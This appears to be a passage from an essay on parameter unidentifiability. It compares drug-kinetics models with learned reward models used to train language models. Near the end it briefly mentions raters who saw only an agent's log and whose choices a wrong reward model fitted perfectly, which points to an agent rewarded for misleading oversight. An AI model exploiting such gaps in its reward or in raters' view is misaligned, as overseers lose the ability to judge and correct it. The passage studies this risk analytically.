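Scientists mostly use physical models to make predictions, and a parameter that doesn't affect those predictions can safely remain unknown. All four explanations of the drug's curve give the same predictions for a second tablet, or for two tablets at once, so a doctor who will only prescribe tablets doesn't need to know F or V.

A reward function is used to choose actions. When a system is trained to maximise it, a direction in parameter space that did not affect predictions about the original comparison pairs can determine which answer the system gives.

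People also act on physical models, so the contrast isn't absolute. Suppose the first row of the drug table is true, but a doctor believes the second and wants an injection to produce a concentration of 20 mg/L. The doctor assumes a volume of 20 litres and gives 400 mg. The real volume is 10 litres, so the concentration is 40 mg/L, twice the target. Epidemiologists face similar decisions, and *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* considers what undetermined parameters mean for assessing interventions against a disease.

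The difference is in how many options people consider and how they find them. A doctor compares a few doses, most of which resemble doses that other patients have already received. Training a language model amounts to searching a vast number of possible answers, guided by the learned reward. An engineer who let a computer search millions of designs using a poorly determined physical model would run much the same risk as a language model developer.

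### Physical models are wrong too

Misspecification affects biological models as well as models of human feedback, because biological models leave out most of what happens in a cell. Wieland and colleagues quote the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. The directions in parameter space that the data don't determine can also cause problems for biological models when conditions change.

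The swapped rates show why. After a tablet, the slower of the two rates controls the late decline in concentration. Suppose that pregnancy raises a patient's elimination rate by half and changes nothing else. The half-life of the late decline then falls from 2.8 hours to 1.8 if elimination is slower (first row of the table), but stays at 2.8 if absorption is slower (third row). Samples from before the pregnancy fit both cases perfectly, so they can't determine which will happen.

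A drug has flip-flop kinetics when it is absorbed more slowly than it is eliminated. Eke discusses this in long-acting injections such as cabotegravir and rilpivirine, two HIV drugs that enter the blood from a muscle over weeks or months. A model with slow elimination may fit the drug concentrations well even though slow absorption causes their gradual decline. A doctor who relies on that model could misjudge how long the drug will persist after treatment stops, and low concentrations during that period can allow the virus to develop resistance. Eke adds that direct evidence on flip-flop kinetics in pregnancy is still limited for many drugs.

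White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that the standard remedy, choosing experiments to pin down the remaining parameters, may bring into play details that the model left out, so that it no longer fits the data well. The same could happen with preferences. If an analyst adds pairs that set a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one, annotators may start judging by something that never mattered in the original pairs, such as whether an answer cites sources.

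A modeller can at least tell from a bad fit that something is missing. Models sometimes fit human feedback badly too, but the wrong model perfectly fitted the choices of the raters who saw only an agent's log. Exposing that mistake would require showing the raters what had happened, much as working out which of the drug's two rates is which requires an injection.
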